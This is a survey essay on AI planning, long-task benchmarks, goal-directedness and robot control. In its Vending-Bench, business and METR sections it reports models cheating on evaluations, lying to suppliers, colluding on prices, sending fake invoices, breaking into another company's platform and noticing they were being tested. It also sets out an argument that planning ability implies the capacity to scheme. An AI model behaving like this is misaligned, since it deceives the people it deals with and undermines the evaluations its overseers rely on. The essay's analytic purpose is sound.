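| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Recall can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the disguised problems. In its written reasoning, it often recognised Blocksworld and three other kinds of problem from their structure, but it never recognised the remaining four kinds. It still solved 134 problems of those four kinds with the names disguised, compared with 141 undisguised.

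Other models still depend heavily on names. When Debnath and colleagues renamed more and more of the terms in small Blocksworld problems, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent, although the shortest plans stayed the same. The model attempted every problem but wrote more impossible actions. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports steep drops for several reasoning models. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini first translated the disguised terms back into meaningful ones, and its success rate rose from 60 to 98 per cent, so it could evidently solve most of the problems once it had worked out what they were about. With a more effective disguise, translation helped two models less, raising one from 40 to 64 per cent and the other from 33 to 55.

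The comparison with Scorpion Maidu is also less even than the totals suggest. The planner ran on a single processor core, while the models needed large clusters of chips. Any valid plan counted, however long, and classical planners are still well ahead at the much harder task of finding the shortest plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. This always works and requires hardly any search, but with hundreds of blocks it takes great care. The models did best on problems with repetitive plans and worse on Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a maze and a bad push can be impossible to undo. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The results may therefore reflect how carefully the models work more than how well they search.

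### Does a model need an outside checker?

In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, but can still help with planning. They proposed a setup called LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests a plan and a separate program checks it against the correct rules. If the program finds a fault, the model tries again.

The claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer holds for the best of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved two-thirds of a hard set of 360 problems without any feedback. A program that checks plans is still useful, because Gemini failed on the other 115 problems and it took such a program to show which plans were valid.

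But a model can now write some of the checks itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar computer games in a setup where it could run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. The check still comes from a program outside the neural network, as Kambhampati recommended, but nobody had to supply it. This check is less trustworthy than one that starts with the right rules, because the model had to work out the rules and could have misunderstood them.

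### Making a plan and carrying it out

A model can fail at a long task because it had a bad plan or because it made a mistake while following a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these causes by giving models the plan. Each model had a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn, the researchers told it which words to look up, and it had to add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

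Small models that were almost perfect on a single turn lost track of the correct total after many turns, while larger models lasted much longer. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, only partly because the text grew longer. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes than after a correct record of the same length. Making models bigger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before each answer largely did. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps in a single turn.

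They also pointed out that a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. By LeCun's formula for compounding error, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right has an even chance of completing about 693. The formula ignores the possibility of correcting mistakes, but it helps explain how a model that seems barely better on short questions can finish much longer tasks. It also means that a collapse in accuracy on long problems is poor evidence that a model can't plan.

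### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this on more realistic work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time for tasks without reliable human results.
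2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the time horizon and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a third of the time on tasks twice as long.

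The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

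By May 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating also made it hard to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

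*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer than earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

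The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the earlier analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its calculation cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

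Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the rate at which models improve can change even while the trend on METR's chart stays straight.

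### Working out the rules by acting

Planning problems and METR's tasks come with clear instructions, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, has none. The player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve every game, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes to do so.

The best model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, both records at the time.

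The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard one keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. This difference in memory affected scores more than how much the model reasoned. At its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent with notes alone and 98 per cent with the fuller memory. It could evidently work out the games but often failed to write down what it would need later. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage with notes. But human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapted setup may be the fairer comparison with people.

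With the fuller memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote the rules of a game in a compact code of its own and used them to plan several moves ahead. This is direct evidence that the system built a world model by acting and then used it to plan, which the theorem by Richens and colleagues couldn't show. But the games are much simpler than ordinary life, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes until the player acts, and each level has a definite end.

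### Getting better with practice

Someone who starts a new job usually gets better at it over the following weeks. A language model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed afterwards, so the model can keep what it learns during a task only as text it can still read, such as its notes or a summary of earlier work. The research group Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based adventure game. That part has 21 objectives and takes a person two to four hours to play once.

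The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), were poor. Over 30 plays, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's 20. In this game, careless play uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, random play lost 3.5, and both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also kept choosing similar decks, though they had many unscored plays to experiment with. When given a guide with an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Poor note-taking therefore wasn't the whole problem, since they also made poor use of someone else's notes.

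This had changed by the autumn. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's reports. The best human player had used it too, but Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy. Frontier models now score above the median person on average, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

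A high score could come from being good at the game from the start, so Epoch AI also compares models given ten plays with models given two. In July, the extra practice made no difference or lowered the score. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting, and other leading models two or three more. Models can therefore learn from notes, though the improvement may not continue. Epoch AI stopped testing 18 plays because the extra ones had little effect, and an outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Mistakes are also harder to trace in Earthborne Rangers than in ARC-AGI-3, where a player sees the effect of each action at once, because a poor choice of deck may lower the score only hours later.

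### Work that no program can grade

Models do worse on tasks where success can't be defined exactly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

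Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons expected from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The expected horizons were estimated from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

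The best language models can now write valid plans of hundreds of steps, discover the rules of unfamiliar games, and finish some software tasks that take people days. It is therefore false to say that language models cannot plan, though that was a fair summary of the evidence in 2023. It is still reasonable to say that their planning is much less dependable when mistakes stay hidden or take a long time to show up. None of the tests in which they fall short involves a body, so robotics wouldn't obviously fix this problem. Brooks's hospital planner would face the same problem every day. A program can check whether a bed fits through a door, but it may take a year of running the dialysis ward to find out that the staffing plan was wrong.

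## Does general intelligence need goals of its own?

A hospital would give Brooks's planner the goal of designing a dialysis ward. The planner would have to keep to that goal for a year or more, through delays and side issues, and a system that handles short instructions well may fail at this. But the planner wouldn't have to form a goal of its own, such as campaigning for a new clinic across town.

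People who say that general intelligence needs goals, motivation or autonomy can mean any of these. In *Autonomy for AGI*, Castelfranchi agrees that autonomy is a key concept for generally intelligent systems, but a reliable servant and a rebel are both autonomous in some sense. Legg and Hutter's measure requires an agent to pursue goals well, but the environment supplies the reward, so the agent never has to decide what to aim for. The scale by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't even require a system to act unless someone asks.

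Any planner also sets sub-goals. Brooks's planner might decide, without being told to, to find out how long patients wait for transport, because that helps it design the ward. Few people would deny that a general intelligence needs to set sub-goals. People disagree about whether it also needs final goals of its own, which don't serve anyone's instructions.

### What a model that only answers lacks

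In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *Autonomy the missing AGI ingredient* that AI models lacked autonomy, a group of abilities that any AGI would need. Developers had trained GPT-3, for example, to reproduce a fixed collection of text. After training, it could use whatever was in the current request, but it kept nothing from one request to the next, and only people could change its weights. nostalgebraist thought that calling this a flaw was close to a category mistake, because nobody had trained such models for autonomy and there were hardly any good tests of it.

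Most of the missing abilities involve memory and learning. An AGI should be able to operate for months or years, recall relevant events from long ago and forget what it is unlikely to need. If it learns that a war has ended, it should soon stop acting as though the war were still going on, whatever task it is doing. It should keep adjusting itself without losing its existing skills. While playing a video game, it should remember that it has goals outside the game, and if someone moves it to a different-looking room, it shouldn't assume its task has changed. So nostalgebraist expects an AGI to keep its goals, but nothing on the list requires it to have come up with them itself.

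The post left open how hard autonomy would be to build. It might take very different methods, which would put AGI further off, or only some simple tricks that few people had tried, which would bring it closer. Simple tricks have turned out to achieve a lot. Agents now work for thousands of steps using notes, reminders and summaries, and they can revise their beliefs during a task. But their weights still normally stay fixed while they work, so they can recall only what they or their software saved.

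One commenter on the post took the opposite view, that intelligence is the hard part and autonomy a trivial addition. Chatbots at the time couldn't say what day it was, for example, but fixing that is easy and doesn't make them any smarter. On this view, a system that could answer any question as well as the best experts would be fully intelligent even if it sat idle until someone asked, just as a consultant isn't stupid for waiting for a client. Another commenter suggested that a system could gain memory without gaining goals. A lasting memory of events might let GPT-3 write a coherent novel without making it any more of an agent.

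This is a reasonable point about the word "intelligence", though the consultant has plenty of goals outside work and so isn't an example of a mind without any. But "trivial" was too optimistic as a prediction about engineering. Giving models notes and reminders was easy, while getting models to use them well was much harder, as a test with a vending machine shows.

### A year with a vending machine

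Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can run a simulated business for a year. The model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and is told that only its final bank balance will count. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

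The environment is designed to be difficult. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, and trusted suppliers go out of business. Deliveries run late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, over which a model writes an average of 60 to 100 million tokens.

The following balances come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

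| Model | Developer | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money, while Grok 4.7, a later model from the same developer, made about $10,000 at the same task. But even the best models could earn far more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times as much as Gemini 4 Carbon. This estimate is not an average of what people earned when they tried the task.

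The shortfall probably comes more from weak business skills than from forgetting the goal. Andon Labs found that the top models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, without getting worse, and were good at finding cheap supplies. So the best models can keep to a given goal through thousands of messages. But the goal is a single, explicitly stated number, and every problem that comes up is part of running the business. A real manager must also deal with people who want the business to do something else.

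Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth and, unusually, knew it was in a test. It even remembered from a paper about the benchmark that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. 新智元 reports that it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result, since the model also had trouble with memory. nostalgebraist wanted an AGI to keep its wider situation in mind while playing a game. Fable 5.2 did so, but this apparently made it play worse, so its score is an uncertain guide to how it would run a real shop.

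### Effort and drift

A model can also do badly because it doesn't fully use its abilities. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to measure this separately in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities towards the goal someone gives it. Their tasks required models to gather information, make a mental effort and carry out a plan. They measured the abilities involved with smaller tasks, then compared each model's result on the whole task with the result those abilities should have allowed. For example, a model may be able to measure blocks accurately and work out which ones make the tallest tower. If it builds a shorter tower because it measured each block only once and carelessly, it isn't fully using those abilities.

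Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Prompts urging the models to try harder had only a moderate effect. Effort therefore looks like a trait of a model that is partly separate from its ability. But these models were from early 2025, and developers have since trained their successors much more heavily to complete tasks.

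An agent can also put its effort into the wrong goal. Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in their standing instructions and then pushed them towards competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context. This resembles the fault Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own past actions as evidence of what it ought to do next.

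The drift test includes competing goals, which Vending-Bench lacks, but it is hundreds of times shorter than a Vending-Bench year. Neither result shows how an agent would behave if people spent months trying to persuade it to pursue a different goal.

### When nobody says what to sell

Running a vending machine leaves little room for a model to come up with its own projects. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* leaves more, because it gives a model only the final goal of making a profit, and the model has to think of the business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with names like Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages to strangers, had to deliver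 within 24 hours, and had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude's made eleven sales and lost an average of $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Astra's sold nothing but lost only $89 each, so Astra came first. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that Astra had calculated, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice. An idle business would have beaten all fifteen. Astra was trying to maximise profit, and doing nothing was a defensible way to do it, so its inaction doesn't show that it had no drive. Three days is also too short for most new companies to become profitable, and there were no human founders to compare the models with.

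Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with fewer rules, in which seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Almost all had chosen to sleep for most of that time, one for over 40 hours without a break. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the email services blocked it, so it began sending strangers invoices instead, for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

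Models evidently still have trouble turning a broad goal into good sub-goals. Neither the sleeping agents nor Qwen had a good idea of what people would pay for. Qwen had plenty of motivation, but it also had no scruples about how to get the money, and it sent fake bills. A desire of their own wouldn't have shown the agents what people would pay for or given Qwen scruples.

### Does a waiter need ambitions?

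In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) nevertheless holds that general intelligence needs internal drives. Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, models general intelligence on animals and defines it as an agent's ability to exploit its environment productively and creatively in almost every situation, including very new ones. The agent does this for itself, not for a user. Animals act because of hunger, curiosity and the urge to explore, which all stem from self-preservation. Minai thinks an agent without any such drives couldn't succeed in a complex and dangerous world.

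Minai also argues that an agent needs goals of its own to be useful. Nobody can specify a goal completely enough to rule out every harmful way of reaching it, or foresee every situation an agent will meet, so even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would have to work out much of what to do by itself. Minai thinks this would require thirteen attributes, including creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals it generates internally. An agent with fewer would keep making bad choices or asking for instructions. But the same attributes would let it deceive and disobey, and years of learning could erase the good behaviour its makers had built in. Minai concludes that perfect alignment, in which a system's goals and conduct always fit what people want, is impossible in principle, and that the most anyone can expect is "bounded alignment", in which almost everyone finds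 the agent's behaviour acceptable almost all of the time.

The argument from usefulness shows that a waiter needs sub-goals, but not that it needs final goals of its own. If a customer drops a fork, a good waiter brings another without being told, and the restaurant's goal of serving dinner is enough to explain this. Exploration doesn't require a separate drive either. GPT-6 Astra explored games that came without instructions and worked out their rules, but it did so to win them, as the test required. The argument from animals has the same weakness as the argument that intelligence needs a body because every known example has one. Animals had to evolve built-in drives because evolution couldn't give them instructions, but engineers can build drives into a machine or give it instructions.

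Minai's warning about learning still holds despite these objections. An agent that learns for years may change in ways its makers didn't intend, wherever its original goals came from.

### Can the ability come without the drive?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, argues that general problem-solving and goal pursuit are inseparable, without assuming that a general intelligence needs drives like an animal's. The core of the argument is as follows:

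1. A general intelligence can build a model of any new situation, including one unlike anything it has met before.
2. The model is useful only if the system can also plan with it.
3. Planning always aims at some outcome, so a general intelligence needs a goal whenever it thinks, though the goal can be anything.
4. The machinery that plans a route through an unfamiliar field of mathematics could also plan a deception.
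5. A system that can do really original work must therefore have the machinery for scheming.

Ruthenis made this argument when the best language models seemed to adapt existing skills to new questions without inventing new skills. On that view, the models were relatively safe only because they lacked general planning, and gaining that ability would make them dangerous. They already contained so much knowledge that the first model to gain it might quickly surpass people. Training good habits into a model might then fail as a safety method, because a planner can find ways around its own habits, as a person with a phobia can get rid of it through therapy.

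Ruthenis also holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. One reply used a simple sum to show how a gradual change could look just as sudden:

$$a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

Here *a* is a fixed amount and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 only increases the total from 2*a* to 2.5*a*, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5*a* to 10*a*. Steady improvement in one factor can therefore produce a sudden, large gain in what a system can do, without any new mechanism. Small gains in accuracy have a similar effect on the length of task a model can finish.

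People who think that a model's ability and drive can vary independently can cite the results from Everitt and colleagues, in which models of equal ability didn't all put the same effort into using it. Vending-Bench adds some evidence that how well a model pursues a goal doesn't determine what it will do to reach it. GPT-6 Astra made more money than GPT-6 Sol, yet Andon Labs never found it lying, while Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

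But Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged those lower amounts. This supports Ruthenis on one point, because the skills that help a model negotiate honestly also help it invent a convincing quote. It also shows that a model doesn't need goals of its own to be dangerous, since the goal of making money came from Andon Labs. And honest conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it seems, because some models can tell when they are being tested.

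The remaining disagreement is about whether a highly capable system will pursue goals that nobody gave it. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform. METR judged in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The agents could have acquired that goal without being instructed to pursue it, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to a high score. This fits Ruthenis's expectation that greater ability brings greater danger. But opponents would expect the same behavior if the drive came from the training method rather than the ability itself.

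To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need systems that are equally good at new kinds of problem but learned in different ways, some through rewards for results and others mainly by prediction or imitation. If Ruthenis is right, the systems should all be about equally able to pursue goals across different settings, and any change that weakened this ability should also make them worse at original work. If a system can have the ability without the drive, some of them should be able to solve problems that nobody has solved before and then tend to do nothing more until someone asks. Researchers should test the systems in situations where they couldn't easily tell that it was a test and where pursuing a goal of their own would bring some advantage.

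## Can a general language model control a robot?

If acting in the physical world takes something that language and vision can't supply, a general language model should fail at controlling a robot. For years hardly anyone could test this, because language models didn't choose the robot's movements. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model divided a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like getting a rag, and other software moved the robot. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that producing the movements turned out to be a bigger obstacle than planning the steps. In 2026 general models began to produce the movements too.

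### How much the model does itself

An engineer can connect a model to a robot in several ways. One is direct control, in which the model chooses each movement. It may set the force at every joint, but with an arm it usually specifies the gripper's position and angle, and geometry software calculates the joint angles.

The model can also write a control program that reads the sensors and drives the motors many times a second without calling the model. It can train a policy by writing the reward and running reinforcement learning in a simulator, then let the resulting network drive the robot. Or it can supervise a policy that someone else has trained, such as a VLA, and accept, change or replace each movement the policy outputs.

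Direct control is the best test of what the model itself has learned. A model that supervises a VLA may succeed because of the robot data the VLA was trained on, and a model that writes a control program can rely on other people's code. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes tests in which models wrote such programs. Their success rates dropped sharply when they had to write steps like planning a grasp themselves instead of calling a ready-made function.

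### July 2026

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tried all of these methods with twelve models from five developers. The robots included a real four-legged robot and three simulated ones: an arm in a kitchen, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and a humanoid with 29. The study also included simple exercises such as balancing a pendulum.

The arm had tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model got new images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. When the models controlled the arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach and touch the right object.

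The humanoid was the hardest robot to control. No model got it up from the floor, whether by moving its joints directly, writing programs or training policies. The best models wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. The simulator paused while a model decided what to do, so slow thinking doesn't explain these failures. Without the pauses, a model would have needed to make about 83 decisions a second to control the legs. The models could make only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

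Poor perception partly explains the models' trouble with the arm. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor to move over the gripper camera's picture, which told them what was at that point and how far away it was. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. Coloured depth maps contained similar information but made little difference, perhaps because the models couldn't pick out the part they needed.

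General models did far better supervising a ready-made VLA than controlling the robot directly, but every one of them did worse as a supervisor than the VLA did alone. Mythos Preview overruled the VLA too often. But on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete, Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Supervision by a general model therefore helped with unfamiliar tasks, but mostly made performance worse on familiar ones.

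The real four-legged robot came with a walking policy, so the models only had to steer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin, noted that it was to the left of a mark in the centre of the picture, and concluded that the way was clear. But the bin was straight ahead, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. Every model failed to complete a single lap of the office corridors, usually because it lost track of where it was.

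### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics there, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams calls the results after five attempts "astonishingly good". One painting is weak evidence, but a much larger test soon followed.

RoboDojo is a benchmark with 42 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, and its public ranking listed 40 policies trained on robot data. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, the benchmark's own report on Astra, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put no trained policy between the model and the robot and did no further training. At each turn, Astra received three camera images, the positions of the grippers and a description of the task, then set a new target for one or both arms. It got no depth measurements and no ready-made skills such as "pick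 up". After each movement, the software reported how far the gripper had ended up from the target.

Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials, which put it above all 40 policies. (Williams notes that it held first place only briefly.) The best of the policies, DM0.5, had 19.3 per cent. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of task:

| Success rate (%) | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
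|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (standard and randomised scenes) | 30.5 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 1.7 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Astra's lead comes from generalisation and open-ended instructions. According to *RoboDojo* (2026), the open-ended tasks require skills from the training data, but in new contexts and for new goals. The trained policies evidently had trouble transferring their skills, while Astra could read the instruction. Astra did badly where a small error ruins the attempt. It never inserted tubes into a rack, while DM0.5 succeeded 59 per cent of the time. It knocked over its own tower while reaching for the next block, and completed the tower in only 2 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for another policy.

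The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra received written descriptions of the tasks and how they were scored, and the policies did not. But Astra's weak results don't seem to come from misunderstanding the tasks. In a tile-matching game, Zhang and colleagues saw it choose the right tile, yet it never completed the task in 50 attempts. When they showed it one correct example of each task, its success rate on matched trials fell from 22.9 per cent to 17.9 per cent with pictures and 12.9 per cent with a written account. They don't know why, but one possibility is that Astra didn't need the example to work out what to do, and copied positions from it that were wrong for the new scene.

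In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues interfered with the robot on eight pick-up tasks that Astra could normally do. Astra succeeded at all eight with the camera images upside down. When they reversed the directions of the axes, it succeeded at four. In one of these four, after the camera showed the near edge of the table, Astra wrote that it had forward and back reversed, then corrected the error. When they shifted every movement at random by about 10 centimetres, it succeeded at three. Using camera feedback to correct movements in this way is closed-loop control, though eight tasks are too few to measure how good Astra is at it.

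Like the models in Anthropic's July study, Astra did better with a VLA's help than alone. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra scored 37.8 out of 100 in *RoboDojo* tests alone and 62.6 with a VLA called π0.5. The VLA supplied 86 per cent of the control steps, and Astra supplied the rest.

### On real robots

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real arms because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Other groups have had more success. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its hole in only 2 of 20.

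Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave nine models direct control of a real pair of robot arms for six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a cap on a pen. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48 per cent with credit for partial success, but models rarely finished a task. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October, though it can't keep doubling for long because the maximum is 100 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also graded the attempts from video, including its own. But models improved quickly on other hardware too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts at 16 tasks with two real arms, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded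 a T-shirt, which no model had done in that test before.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Stanford and Caltech, used Astra to run a real humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. Astra first chose where the robot should go to look around. It then used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which served as its memory of things out of view. A person then said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton on the way. The system worked out from stored images which drawer held the medicine, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw out the carton.

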